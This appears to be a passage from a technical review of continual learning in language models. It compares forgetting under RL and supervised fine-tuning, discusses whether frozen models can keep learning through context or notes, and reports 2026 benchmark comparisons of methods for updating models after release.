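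For the toy task, Shenfeld and colleagues could also calculate the labels that would move the network as little as possible. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. RL's advantage therefore comes from training on the model's own attempts, which keeps the model close to what it already does, rather than from having a reward. They support this with a proof that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training ends at the fully successful policy closest to the original. The proof measures KL in the opposite direction, from the new policy to the old, but in the toy experiment that version predicted forgetting almost as well.

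KL divergence predicts forgetting less reliably in other experiments. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between the two, so KL divergence explains about 27% of the variation in forgetting on a straight-line fit. For one small Llama model, SFT on its own earlier answers shifted the model less than SFT on another model's answers, yet caused more forgetting. KL divergence on the new task seems to be a useful warning sign of forgetting, but it doesn't always predict it. Shenfeld and colleagues themselves say that nobody knows why a large shift on a new task should damage old knowledge, or whether the pattern holds for the largest models.

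### Forgetting over a series of tasks

A continual learner faces many tasks in succession, so small losses could add up. Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, which reads both images and text, on seven tasks in a row without returning to earlier ones. By the end, accuracy on science questions had fallen from 95.2% to 76.1% under SFT and from 95.6% to 93.0% under GRPO. Averaged over all seven tasks, the final score was below the best score by 10.4 points under SFT and 2.3 points under GRPO.

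Training also changed the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a general test that was not among the seven tasks. SFT reduced the score from 47.5% to 30.6%, while GRPO raised it slightly to 48.3%. SFT on all seven tasks at once reduced it to 33.2%, so learning the tasks one after another accounted for only part of the drop. Not all RL methods avoided the drop, as ReMax reduced the score to 35.4%.

Lai and colleagues set the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, ten times higher for SFT than for RL. This may explain some of the difference, though the search over settings in *RL's Razor* suggests it can't explain all of it.

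The researchers' explanation is that GRPO makes no update when all attempts at a problem earn the same reward, whereas SFT pushes the model towards the given answer even if the problem is far too hard for it. This is plausible but incomplete. When they removed problems that the model always failed at the start, average forgetting under GRPO rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points. If those problems had no effect, removing them should not have made forgetting worse.

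*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that these tests were too easy. Lai and colleagues' datasets were two to seven years older than the model, so it may have seen similar material in pretraining. Luo and colleagues chose five datasets from 2025, on medicine, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. Their models started with low scores on most of these tasks and generally gave the correct answers lower probabilities than in the earlier tests.

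This time, the model trained with RL forgot a great deal. GRPO raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the navigation task from 20.8% to 46.1%, but training on the next task, mathematics, reduced it to 11.0%, well below where it started. GRPO also lowered the model's average on a range of other tests from 59.5% to 53.1%, though SFT lowered it further, to 44.9%.

We can use the published figures to calculate how much of what each model learned was later lost. In the table, the score after learning is the score right after training on each task for Luo and colleagues, and the best score from that point on for Lai and colleagues.

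| Study and method | Average before training | Average after learning each task | Average at the end | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues, SFT | 49.5% | 64.4% | 54.0% | 70% |
| Lai and colleagues, GRPO | 49.5% | 62.3% | 60.0% | 18% |
| Luo and colleagues, SFT | 34.7% | 62.8% | 40.3% | 80% |
| Luo and colleagues, GRPO | 34.5% | 59.3% | 48.5% | 44% |

GRPO forgot less than SFT in both studies, but how much it forgot differed between them. Part of the reason is that the newer tasks left the model more to learn. GRPO gained about 25 points on them, compared with 13 on the older ones, so the model probably had to change more. A simulation by Chen and colleagues supports this explanation, because RL began to cause forgetting when the new task was far from what the model already did. The studies also used different models and training settings, so the age of the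 datasets may not fully explain the difference.

Developers often add a KL penalty to GRPO, but it usually compares the new and old models only on the current task. Luo and colleagues argue that the comparison should use the old tasks, because that is where forgetting happens. They prove that

$$|\eta_{\text{before}} - \eta_{\text{after}}| \le B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar{D}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the average reward on an old task before and after the new training, $B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ is the maximum length of a response in tokens, and $\bar{D}$ is the average KL divergence per token on the old task. If rewards run from 0 to 1, responses have at most 200 tokens and $\bar{D}$ is 0.0001, accuracy on the old task can fall by at most 10 points. Distance on the new task is a good substitute for $\bar{D}$ only if the two tasks are similar. This would help explain why distance on the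 new task predicted forgetting well in some experiments and less well in others.

Developers often no longer have the data from old tasks. Luo and colleagues therefore mark the weights that moved most during earlier tasks and penalise later changes to them. With this method, the 4-billion-weight model finished with an average of 67.3%, compared with 55.9% for the best of the other RL methods. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave 56.2%. So a model can learn a series of difficult tasks through RL and keep most of what it learned, but here it needed a method designed for continual learning.

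These forgetting studies measure ordinary accuracy, which would barely change if the success rate on a problem fell from 1% to 0.01%. RL could preserve a model's average performance on old tasks while removing some of its rarer solutions, as it did in the pass@k tests. Accuracy is also a poor measure of how a model writes. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that RLVR allows a model's language to drift more than SFT does, and proposes that new kinds of task make this worse. This seems plausible because a reward for the final answer doesn't directly limit the wording of the reasoning before it.

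### Loss of plasticity

A network can also lose the ability to learn. Dohare and colleagues showed this in *Nature* in 2024 by training networks on long series of image-recognition tasks and on RL problems. With standard methods, the networks got steadily worse at learning new tasks, until they did no better than a shallow network. The resets in continual backprop preserved their ability to learn.

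These networks were small and started from random weights. Evidence on large pretrained models is thinner, but experiments by Luo and colleagues offer some indirect support for Lampinen's view that the problem is much milder in them. After three earlier tasks, training with GSPO, a variant of GRPO, still raised the model's accuracy on the fourth task, puzzles, from 24.8% to 87.8%. But Dohare and colleagues found a decline that developed over far longer series of tasks. A proper test in a large model would need hundreds of tasks and, at each stage, a comparison with a fresh copy trained only on the current task.

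Protection against forgetting can also make learning harder. When Luo and colleagues added the usual KL penalty to GRPO, their smallest model's average score right after learning each task fell from 55.9% to 48.8%. The 4-billion-parameter model's score fell by less than a point.

RL may also make correct answers too rare for the model to learn from. If a model solves a problem in 14 of 128 attempts, a group of eight attempts has about a 60% chance of including a success. If training then makes the model strongly favor a wrong answer and its success rate drops to one in 10,000, that chance falls to 0.08%, and more RL on the problem would seldom correct the mistake. This differs from the loss of plasticity that Dohare and colleagues found, because the model might still learn the right answer from a worked example.

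### Keeping knowledge and acquiring it

Continual learning requires a model to learn new things and to forget little of what it already knows. Low forgetting alone is not enough, since even a frozen model achieves it.

Lai and colleagues trained a model on a series of tasks that included questions about pathology images, on which the original model scored 21.8%. At the end of the series, the model trained with SFT scored 62.2% on these questions, while the one trained with GRPO scored only 41.3%. The GRPO model retained the older tasks much better but learned this one much less well. More training might have narrowed the gap, but the result fits the earlier argument that a reward is a poor way to teach facts a model can't guess.

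GRPO makes no updates on questions that the model always fails. This may contribute to both results, because without updates the model keeps its old knowledge but learns nothing about the answers.

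## Whether a model can be trained to keep learning without changing its weights

The forgetting studies measured what training had put into a model's weights. A developer could also use RL to make a model better at learning from what it reads and tries on the job, then leave its weights frozen after release. This is the main reply to the claim that RL can't produce continual learning. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel presents its supporters' argument that nobody may need to update the weights after release if in-context learning becomes good enough over long enough periods.

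### A slow loop and a fast loop

The proposal combines two kinds of learning. Before release, RL slowly changes the model's weights over many batches of attempts. Within each attempt, the weights stay fixed and the model adapts quickly to what it has seen so far. RL can improve this adaptation if attempts are long enough for what the model learns early on to improve its later results.

Suppose a developer creates thousands of artificial companies. At each company, all invoices from the paper merchant belong to one of four account codes, which the developer picks at random. The model processes ten of these invoices in a row and is told after each one whether its code was right. A model that always gives the same code, or guesses at random each time, gets 2.5 right on average. A model that tries the codes one by one and then sticks to the one that works makes 1.5 mistakes on average, so it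 gets 8.5 right. RL makes this strategy more frequent because it earns more reward. The weights can then store a way to find the right code, which they can't store directly because it differs from company to company.

In symbols, training looks for the weights $\theta$ that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M)}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k\right], \qquad a_k \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_k)$$

where $M$ is a company from the collection $p(M)$, $a_k$ is the model's answer to invoice $k$, $r_k$ is the reward for it, and $h_k$ is everything the model has seen at that company so far. If $K$ is 1, there are no earlier invoices to learn from, and the model gains nothing from learning. Much of today's RLVR is closer to this case, since each task starts from a clean state. A long task can still reward some learning between its own steps, for example when a model has to find its way around unfamiliar program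 code.

One could write the fast loop in the notation of *Continual Learning Exam* as $s_{n+1} = U_\theta(s_n, e_n)$, because the frozen model itself makes each change to the stored state $s$. The experience $e_n$ determines what the agent learns through this update process, which the weights $\theta$ determine.

This arrangement avoids the information problem described earlier, because the reward only has to select a strategy. However, training selects a strategy that suits the artificial companies. If none of them reorganises its accounts, the model may go on using code 4100 after week six, because training always rewarded sticking to a proven code. The developer can add reorganisations, but can't foresee every kind of change. The proposal therefore depends on whether a model that has practised many kinds of learning will also learn in situations unlike those it practised.

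### Early experiments

Researchers first demonstrated the two loops in small networks. In 2016, Duan and colleagues, in *RL²*, and Wang and colleagues, in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, independently used RL to train recurrent networks on families of tasks. A recurrent network carries a set of internal numbers from one step to the next, and these can change while the weights stay fixed. The networks also received their previous action and reward as input. In one kind of task, the network had to find the best of several slot machines with unknown payouts. After training, the frozen networks could explore a new set of machines and then settle on a good one. On small problems, Duan and colleagues' network performed nearly as well as algorithms that people had designed for the task. This approach became known as meta-RL.

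Algorithm distillation, which Laskin and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses imitation instead of reward in the slow loop. They recorded RL agents improving at many related tasks, then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict each agent's next action from the recording so far. The trained transformer improved from one episode to the next on new tasks from the same family without changing its weights, which researchers call in-context RL.

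It is hard to tell whether such a model has learned how to learn. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes compares the model to someone who watches a friend take 20 tries to beat an opponent in a video game, then sits down and wins on the second try. The observer may only have learned how to beat that opponent. Byrnes proposes ending the training recordings well before the original agent has finished improving. If the transformer then does better than anything in its training data, it has learned more than the solutions. In a discussion with Byrnes, a defender of in-context RL first thought that a graph in *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents* showed this, but withdrew the claim because the graph probably covered only the beginning of the original agent's training.

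The same commenter points to a later system, OmniRL, which trained on randomly generated tasks and then adapted to other kinds of tasks. The commenter says that it handles only tasks with a limited set of observations and actions, and that it doesn't beat a decent RL agent trained for the specific task. So a model can adapt without changing its weights, even to tasks somewhat different from those it trained on, but these experiments don't show a frozen model learning a difficult new field.

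### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes argued in March 2026 that training a model to keep learning without changing its weights will not work for what he calls "real" continual learning. His examples are AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games by playing against itself, and a person who spends 20 years in a new career. These learners acquire new ways of thinking as well as new facts, and they can discover things that nobody has shown them. Keeping a file of account codes would not count as continual learning by this standard.

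His argument has roughly these steps:

1. A system like AlphaZero gets its ability from millions of changes to its weights, with later changes building on earlier ones.
2. A released language model has frozen weights, so whatever it learns must exist in text or in its activations, which are the intermediate results of its calculations.
3. To learn as much as the other system, the frozen model would have to reproduce the effect of those millions of changes without making them.
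4. No practical network can do this, and no practical training method would find one that could.
5. The only practical way to get the result is therefore to run a learning algorithm that really changes the weights.

Byrnes does not claim that the task is impossible in principle, since an ideal learner with unlimited computation could consider every possible program, including AlphaZero's own training algorithm. But real training searches only what a fixed transformer can compute. He adds that even ambitious automated searches for new learning algorithms search a space of about 100 bits, far less information than a learning algorithm's source code contains.

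Byrnes accepts that a model can learn a small amount without changing its weights. Von Oswald and colleagues found in 2022 that in-context learning can imitate a few steps of weight updates. Byrnes accepts that future models might match what a group of human geniuses could do in a minute, but not what the group could do in a century of working together, such as developing entirely new sciences.

Byrnes first made the argument about imitation, in which a model watches another system learn. In the discussion he extended it to any attempt to train a model to learn continually, explicitly including RLVR. The extension is less secure, because a model trained by reward doesn't have to reproduce any particular algorithm as long as it gets good results. The model that finds an account code by elimination, for example, does not simulate thousands of weight updates. Byrnes must also assume that any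 system able to learn as much would need a comparable amount of sequential change, and that a frozen model can't provide it.

### A model that has never seen linear algebra

Byrnes illustrates this assumption with a thought experiment. Suppose a developer trains a language model on data that excludes linear algebra (the mathematics of vectors and matrices) and everything that depends on it. The developer then puts several linear algebra textbooks into the model's context window and asks difficult questions whose answers are not in the books. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail.

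His reason is that a transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer can use results only from the layers below it, including their results for earlier tokens. Concepts in linear algebra build on one another, so understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. Suppose, for illustration, that the model needs ten layers to work out each new concept from the text. A chain of eight concepts then needs 80 layers, and a model with 60 can't work out the last two. An ordinary model avoids this because training has built the concepts into its weights, so it can make sense of the word "matrix" in its early layers.

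A person who doesn't know linear algebra would also find the textbook unintelligible at first. Over several weeks of study, her brain changes and the sentences become clear to her. She would probably take notes, but Byrnes thinks the notes don't make the difference. If she could send them back in time, her earlier self would still need weeks of study to understand them.

### The replies and his answers

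One commenter replied that the model can write out its reasoning. The late layers produce a sentence and the early layers read it at the next step, so the number of layers no longer limits the length of a chain of thought. A model with 60 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can run up to 600,000 layers in sequence. It could write itself a clear explanation of matrices, then use it to work out multiplication.

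Byrnes answered that such an explanation is just more textbook material, and the original books already explain matrices clearly. For every token it writes, the model has to process the books and its own reasoning again with the same weights, and it has only one pass through the layers to interpret them.

This answer drops the strict limit on sequential steps and relies instead on the claim that no written explanation could make a difficult new concept usable within a single pass. That may be true of eigenvectors, but it is much less obvious than the limit on layers.

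The same commenter argued that stored activations can substitute for updated weights. A transformer keeps its intermediate results for earlier tokens and uses them when processing later ones. For example, the results stored at the full stop after a good explanation of matrices might contain a compact representation of the concept, which the model could use whenever it needs it. It makes little difference to the prediction of the next token whether the stored results or the weights have changed.

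Byrnes responded that the layers restrict this too. A representation that takes 40 layers to build is available to later tokens only from layer 41 upwards, so a 60-layer model has 20 layers left to use it. Writing the result out as text returns it to the first layer, but a token carries very little information, and the model has to interpret the text again. Another participant asked about an altered transformer whose first layer could read the last layer's earlier results. Byrnes thinks a network with a billion changeable internal numbers could in principle imitate a billion changing weights, but that training would never find such a solution in practice.

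*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) offers a little evidence on whether RL teaches a model to keep track of events in its activations. In a preliminary experiment, Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion weights interacted with a system whose hidden state changed according to a fixed rule. They had to respond to each step with a single token and could not write out their reasoning. When trained with PPO, a policy-gradient method, the models learned a task that depended on local information, but the training budget wasn't enough for them to learn to keep a running count. A model with a notes file could write the count down, so the result casts more doubt on learning through activations than on learning through notes. However, the models were small, and more training might have helped.

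The commenter's last argument was that RL could teach a model to write explanations that its own early layers absorb easily, to produce several versions, and to try another when one hasn't helped. The commenter conceded that current models are bad at this and that RL is an inefficient way to teach it, but pointed out that people also took a long time to develop linear algebra. Byrnes's claim about RLVR contradicts the commenter's argument, but he bases that claim on the same reasoning about millions of updates and gives no separate evidence about RL.

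Byrnes's answer to another objection matters more for long-horizon agents. A commenter suggested that ten years ago the same reasoning would have seemed to rule out AI doing software tasks that take an expert eight hours, since these involve some learning about unfamiliar code. Byrnes replied that such tasks require no learning in his sense, because someone who had read two billion lines of code (about 100 years of reading day and night) could do them by recombining familiar ideas. This reply deals with the counterexample, but it also means his argument rules out fewer tasks. If eight hours of programming require no such learning, six months of bookkeeping may not either. The first commenter similarly suspects that AI systems could automate AI research without ever learning something as deep as linear algebra from scratch.

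### What an experiment could settle

Byrnes is correct that developers freeze the weights and that a single pass through a transformer has a fixed number of sequential steps. Researchers could test his predictions that text can't teach a frozen model many new concepts that build on one another, and that RL can't produce a model able to learn them. They could also test the assumption that valuable long jobs require this kind of learning.

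Byrnes said during the discussion that nobody had run the linear algebra experiment, and no one appears to have published it since. It would be expensive, because a developer would have to train a large model from scratch and remove much of physics, statistics and computer science from its data, since they all use matrices. In a cheaper version, researchers could invent a field in which each definition depends on the one before, and vary the length of the chain while keeping the textbook the same length. If Byrnes is right, a frozen model should do sharply worse once the chain exceeds some length, even with plenty of room to write out its reasoning. An invented field would probably resemble existing mathematics, though, so a model's success there would be less convincing than success with linear algebra.

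*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on recent learning methods, describes an experiment in which a model had to learn to translate Manchu and then Kalamang from material in its context. With ordinary in-context learning, the model lost much of its ability in Manchu once Kalamang was introduced. A version with extra memory layers, whose weights changed during use, nearly recovered its original performance. This is some evidence against relying on the context window alone. But learning a new language mostly means learning new words and grammar for familiar ideas, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model can acquire new concepts.

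The memory layers come from Hope, a Google design that builds on an earlier one called Titans. Both designs also have a slow loop and a fast loop, but the fast loop changes weights. In Titans, training before release prepares a memory module to learn well, and during use the module adjusts its weights in response to surprising input. A developer could therefore train a model to learn without freezing its weights. The largest Titans model in the original experiments had only 760 million weights, and separate memory weights for every user would make it harder to serve many users at once.

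### Rewarding useful notes

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, a blog post, argues that notes could replace weight updates for most practical purposes once models become good at writing and using them. A model can keep good notes about a company, for example, without having to absorb a new science. After each task, it would write short memories that stay in its context window and longer documentation that it could look up.

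Writing a useful note to store in memory is hard because the model has to work out which facts come from its recent experience and which a new copy would already know, then predict how the copy will respond to the note. Reading notes also takes judgement. According to the post, the Kimi K2.5 model tends to bring up a stored note even when it is irrelevant to the question.

The post proposes training both skills with RL. The model finishes a task and writes its notes, fresh copies of it attempt further tasks with those notes, and their results determine the reward. In a simple form, the reward for a set of memories $m$ would be

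$$R(m) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i(m) - \lambda\,|m|$$

where $r_i(m)$ is the score on later task $i$, $|m|$ is the length of the memories in tokens, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for length. Suppose the invoice agent writes a 50-token note that lets later copies book 80% of invoices correctly, and another time writes a 2,000-token note that raises this to 85%. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, the short note earns 0.795 and the long one 0.65, so training would favour the short one.

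If the later tasks always repeat the original one, the model can learn to simply record the answer in its notes. The post suggests, as a rough guess, that 89% of later tasks should be similar to the original, 10% unrelated and 1% identical. The unrelated tasks teach the model to ignore notes that don't apply. Training could also have the model revise its notes over a long series of tasks and reward it for removing outdated entries. An agent trained this way might learn to replace the merchant's old account code in week six.

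The post describes all this as an untested sketch, and measuring the reward would take a lot of computation. If GRPO compares eight sets of notes and tests each on ten later tasks, one group requires 80 extra runs. Ten pass-or-fail results also give a noisy estimate. At a success rate of 80%, chance alone typically shifts the average by about 13 percentage points, so a single group would often rank two similar sets of notes in the wrong order. Training can average out these errors over many groups, but that takes more computation. To reward a lesson that helps only at the year-end audit, the later tasks would need to simulate the rest of the year.

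Space may be less of a problem. The post assumes that the agent has a context window of a million tokens, keeps half of it free for the current task, does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of memories after each. The other half would then fill up in 50 days, or in 500 days if the agent added only 1,000 tokens a day. The post predicts that by then a newer model will have taken over the notes and compressed them. In this scheme, the notes carry knowledge of the job from one model to the next, but the model itself becomes more capable only when the developer releases a new version. The post also warns that a penalty for length could lead models to write dense notes that people find hard to read.

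Several groups have begun training models in this direction. *mem-agent* describes a model with 4 billion weights that keeps its memory in text files and edits them with small programs. Its developers trained it with GSPO, the variant of GRPO mentioned earlier. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes Context-Folding, which trains an agent to open a separate line of work for each part of a task and keep only a summary when that part is done, so the agent needs about a tenth as much active context.

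*Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II* (2026) trains agents in environments where they have to retain information over long tasks. In a shopping task, the agent makes purchases over six sessions, and the conversation is cleared between them. Later purchases depend on the customer's earlier requirements and on what the agent has already bought, so an agent that saved nothing would have to guess. The paper also uses 931 machine-learning tasks and 11,218 software repairs from 93 code repositories. Its training method is on-policy distillation, in which the model makes its own attempts and a teacher guides it token by token. This gives the model much more information than a single reward for the final purchase would, but it requires a teacher that already knows how to keep useful notes.

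Yanxi Chen and six co-authors (2026) propose a framework closer to the sketch in *Prosaic Continual Learning*. One long training run alternates between solving tasks and updating the context, and RL is applied to the whole sequence. RL can therefore reward a decision about what to record when it leads to success several tasks later. The aim is to train a general ability to explore an environment and improve at later tasks, which makes this meta-RL applied to language-model agents.

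Even a model trained well to take notes might do better with some lessons in its weights. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), agents with lessons from past mistakes trained into small add-on weights had a success rate 10.3 percentage points higher on GAIA, a test of general assistant work, than agents that read the lessons in context. This comparison doesn't rule out that using RL to train note-taking could eliminate the difference.

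### Training without resets

An agent also has to deal with the results of its earlier work. The invoice agent may start a Monday with a half-finished payment, an outdated note and a file it put in the wrong folder on Friday. It never encounters these problems in training if every task starts in a fresh environment.

Voss (2026), in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*, describes *No Reset*, a paper by Romain Froger and co-authors that was under review for a 2027 conference. *No Reset* converts two existing tests into sequences of tasks, GAIA2 for general assistant work and SWE-Bench Pro for software repair. The conversation, memory, files and effects of earlier actions carry over from one task to the next. Agents that did well on separate tasks became less reliable in these sequences. The researchers then trained agents with RL on whole sequences, a method they call Seq-RL.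 According to Voss, this made agents more reliable, even on kinds of task that were not in the training, but Voss gives no figures for either gain.

*CRONOS* (2026) makes a similar comparison with robots. The researchers trained two models that turn camera images and instructions into movements, OpenVLA and SpatialVLA, either in separate short episodes or in longer stretches without a reset between tasks. They tested each model on four tasks in a row. Both kinds of training gave similar results on the first task. On the second, in sequences the models had practised, OpenVLA succeeded 40% of the time after training without resets and 26% after training in episodes, while SpatialVLA succeeded 33% and 18% of the time. By the fourth task, OpenVLA's success rate was nearly twice as high after training without resets as after training in episodes, and SpatialVLA's was nearly three times as high.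 The pattern was similar in sequences the models had not practised.

These gains don't necessarily mean that the robots learned anything during the four tasks. A robot that has practised in untidy scenes will cope better with an object that an earlier task left in an awkward place, even if it remembers nothing about that task. Similarly, an agent in Seq-RL might become more reliable because it has learned to ignore irrelevant material left over from earlier tasks, which is useful but is not continual learning.

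Researchers could separate the two by giving an agent the same late task twice, once with its accumulated notes and history and once without them. If the agent has learned from the earlier tasks, it should do better with its history. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compares research agents this way and finds that those with carried-over state generally reach useful solutions earlier, although the advantage varies between models and doesn't always last.

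## How methods for learning after release compare in tests

Running an agent on the same late task with and without its history can show whether it learned from earlier work, but not where a developer should store what it learns. The bookkeeper's corrections could go into the prompt, the weights, a compressed internal state or a record that shifts the model's choices. Each option handles the paper merchant's move from code 4100 to code 4200 differently. In 2026, researchers began comparing several of these options on shared tests.

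### What each method changes

GEPA rewrites the agent's instructions. It runs the agent on some invoices, has a language model review the failures and propose a revised prompt, scores the candidate prompts on a small batch and keeps the best. After several misfiled paper invoices, GEPA might add a line with the new code to the prompt. ACE keeps a playbook of short lessons and edits it item by item, so it can drop the entry for 4100 and add one for 4200 without rewriting the other suppliers' entries.

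SFT trains the model on paper invoices with the correct code, 4200, as the answer. GRPO rewards attempts that give the correct code, so the model learns almost nothing if it hardly ever guesses 4200.

Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) doesn't depend on a lucky guess. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, a later paper than *RL's Razor*, use one model as both teacher and student. The teacher reads the task $x$ together with an example of a good response, $c$. The student reads only the task and writes its own response, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing

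$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, c)\big)$$

In practice, the KL divergence worked better in the opposite direction, from teacher to student. Each update then changes the score of every possible next token in proportion to the teacher's probability for that token minus the student's. Suppose an account code is a single token. The student gives 4100 a probability of 95% and 4200 a probability of 0.1%, while the teacher, whose input includes the correction, gives them 1% and 98%. The update lowers the score of 4100 in proportion to 0.94 and raises the score of 4200 in proportion to 0.98, even if the student has never generated 4200.

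*Self-Distillation Policy Optimization* (SDPO), the method in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), lets a model learn from comments on its own attempt. If the model answers 4100 and the bookkeeper replies "wrong, use 4200", the teacher is the same model with that reply in its context. As *MulFeRL* (2026) explains, SDPO trains the model to match the teacher's probabilities at each token without seeing the feedback, so it needs no separate reward model. Such comments are close to the "semantic feedback" that Patel wanted AI workers to learn from.

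A cartridge is a small, reusable block of stored activations that compresses documents, such as a company's accounting manual. To make one, the model generates thousands of questions and answers about the manual. Training then adjusts the block, but not the model's weights, until a model that loads the block answers much as if the manual were in its context. When the manual changes, the company trains a new block.

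Just-in-time reinforcement learning (JitRL) leaves the weights alone too. The agent stores past attempts with their outcomes, looks up similar ones when an invoice arrives and estimates how much better or worse than average each action turned out. It uses these estimates to adjust the model's output probabilities:

$$\pi'(a \mid s) \propto \pi(a \mid s)\, e^{A(s,a)/\beta}$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ is a possible action, $A$ is its estimated advantage, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the record affects the result. Suppose the model gives 4100 a probability of 90% and 4200 a probability of 5%, and the record gives them advantages of −0.5 and +0.5. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the probability of 4200 rises to 99%. But if the agent has never tried 4200, the record can only make 4100 less likely.

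### New facts through self-distillation

Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether SDFT could teach new facts to a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. They collected about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters in 2025, which occurred after the model's training data ended, and generated questions and answers from them. Some test questions were directly about the articles, while others depended on the new facts without mentioning them, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year.

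| Method | Direct questions, all details correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0% | 0% |
| Further pretraining on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| SFT on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 98% |
| The right article in the context window | 91% | 100% |

With SDFT, the model learned facts it could not have guessed. But a model with frozen weights did slightly better when software always gave it the right article. This favours having the invoice agent look up the code, as long as the look-up is reliable.

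The researchers also trained one model on three skills in turn. The model kept its earlier skills with SDFT, whereas with SFT each skill declined once training moved to the next. SDFT took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. It also depends on the model learning well from its context. On science questions, SDFT did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-weight model, but beat it by four points at 7 billion and seven points at 14 billion. Some trained models picked up phrases such as "Based on the text" from the teacher, although they had been given no text to refer to.

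Shenfeld and colleagues show that SDFT is mathematically equivalent to policy-gradient RL with a particular reward for each token:

$$r_t = \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, c)}{\pi_k(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)}$$

The reward is positive if the example makes the token $y_t$ more probable than it is under the current policy $\pi_k$. A policy gradient can therefore teach new facts if the reward contains enough information about them. Somebody has to supply the answer first, as with the program that marked each digit of the account code.

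### Eight methods on one model

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) defines continual learning as becoming more competent as the world changes. It distinguishes between change in space, where a model encounters a new domain, and change in time, where the task stays the same but facts or circumstances drift. The researchers tested GEPA, ACE, SFT, SDFT, GRPO, SDPO, Cartridges and In-place TTT. In-place TTT adjusts a model's weights while it reads an input and resets them afterwards, so what it learns does not carry over to later inputs.

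All eight started from Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, with its reasoning mode turned off. At each stage, the methods that train all the weights made one pass through 500 examples in batches of 32, or about 16 updates. Each stage took at most an hour on eight H100 processors.

The researchers tested each model on every stage's questions after each round of training. If $R_{i,j}$ is its score on stage $j$ after training on stage $i$, and there are $K$ stages, backward and forward transfer are

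$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}(R_{K,k} - R_{k,k}), \qquad \text{FWT} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=2}^{K}(R_{k-1,k} - R_{0,k})$$

Backward transfer is negative if the model forgets. If an agent scores 90% on supplier codes after learning them and 70% at the end, that drop contributes −20 points. Forward transfer measures whether earlier stages help with a stage the model hasn't reached yet, by comparing its score on that stage with the original model's score, $R_{0,k}$.

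In the test of new domains, the models had to learn to call software tools, then answer questions about financial reports, then answer biology questions. GEPA raised the finance score by almost 40% during the finance stage, but the score fell nearly to its starting level after the biology stage. ACE followed a similar pattern. SDFT was the only method to finish with all three scores at or above the original model's. Cartridges and In-place TTT hardly learned the new tasks.

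This test counted a wrongly formatted answer as a failure, and each task required a different format. A prompt tuned for biology could therefore ruin the finance score without any loss of financial knowledge. Prompt improvements can also last longer than they did here. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026), a technical report from the company RELAI, tested whether such improvements build up over time on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The baseline scored 58.7%, GEPA 66.0% and the best method 76.4%.

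The July comparison tests versions of SDPO and SDFT that differ from the originals. Its SDPO trains the model to prefer its higher-scoring attempts over its lower-scoring ones, without a teacher that reads feedback. Its SDFT uses the model from the previous stage as the teacher, which pulls the student towards its earlier answers. *iSDFT* (2026) calls the original SDFT a "maximum-plasticity choice" because the student's entire target is the answer of a teacher that has read the example. The comparison's finding that distillation is stable but slow to replace old facts may therefore not hold for the original SDFT.

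### Facts that change

For the test of changing facts, the researchers compared copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. Each of three stages had 500 changed facts for training and 50 for testing. The researchers used another 50 unchanged facts to check whether training damaged the model's existing knowledge.

GEPA scored highest on changed facts, with 0.18 at the first stage and 0.24 at the third (a score of 1 means every answer was right). Its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT learned little, and its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO did best among the methods that train all the weights. On changed facts, it averaged 1.6 points above the original model, with a best gain of 6.2 points at the second stage, and losses on unchanged facts did not cancel out these gains.

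According to the abstract, online RL (GRPO) "adapts most effectively to knowledge updates". That holds only among methods that change the weights, since GEPA scored higher by writing facts into the prompt. However, GEPA chose its prompts by their scores on a validation set of changed facts, so it had an advantage over the other methods if the final test used the same facts.

The original test counted many edits that were not real changes, such as reformatted names and reordered lists. After the researchers removed these and gave partial credit for nearly right answers, SDFT and SDPO no longer did much harm to unchanged facts. SFT and SDFT still learned almost none of the changed facts. SDPO and GRPO both reached about 0.22 at the last stage, compared with 0.17 for the original model. These results come from a single random seed.

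### Whether this shows RL teaching new facts

SFT used the right answers and barely improved the model, while GRPO used only whether the model's own answers were right and improved it more. This is the reverse of what one would expect from the information argument, and it counts against the claim that RL can't update what a model knows.

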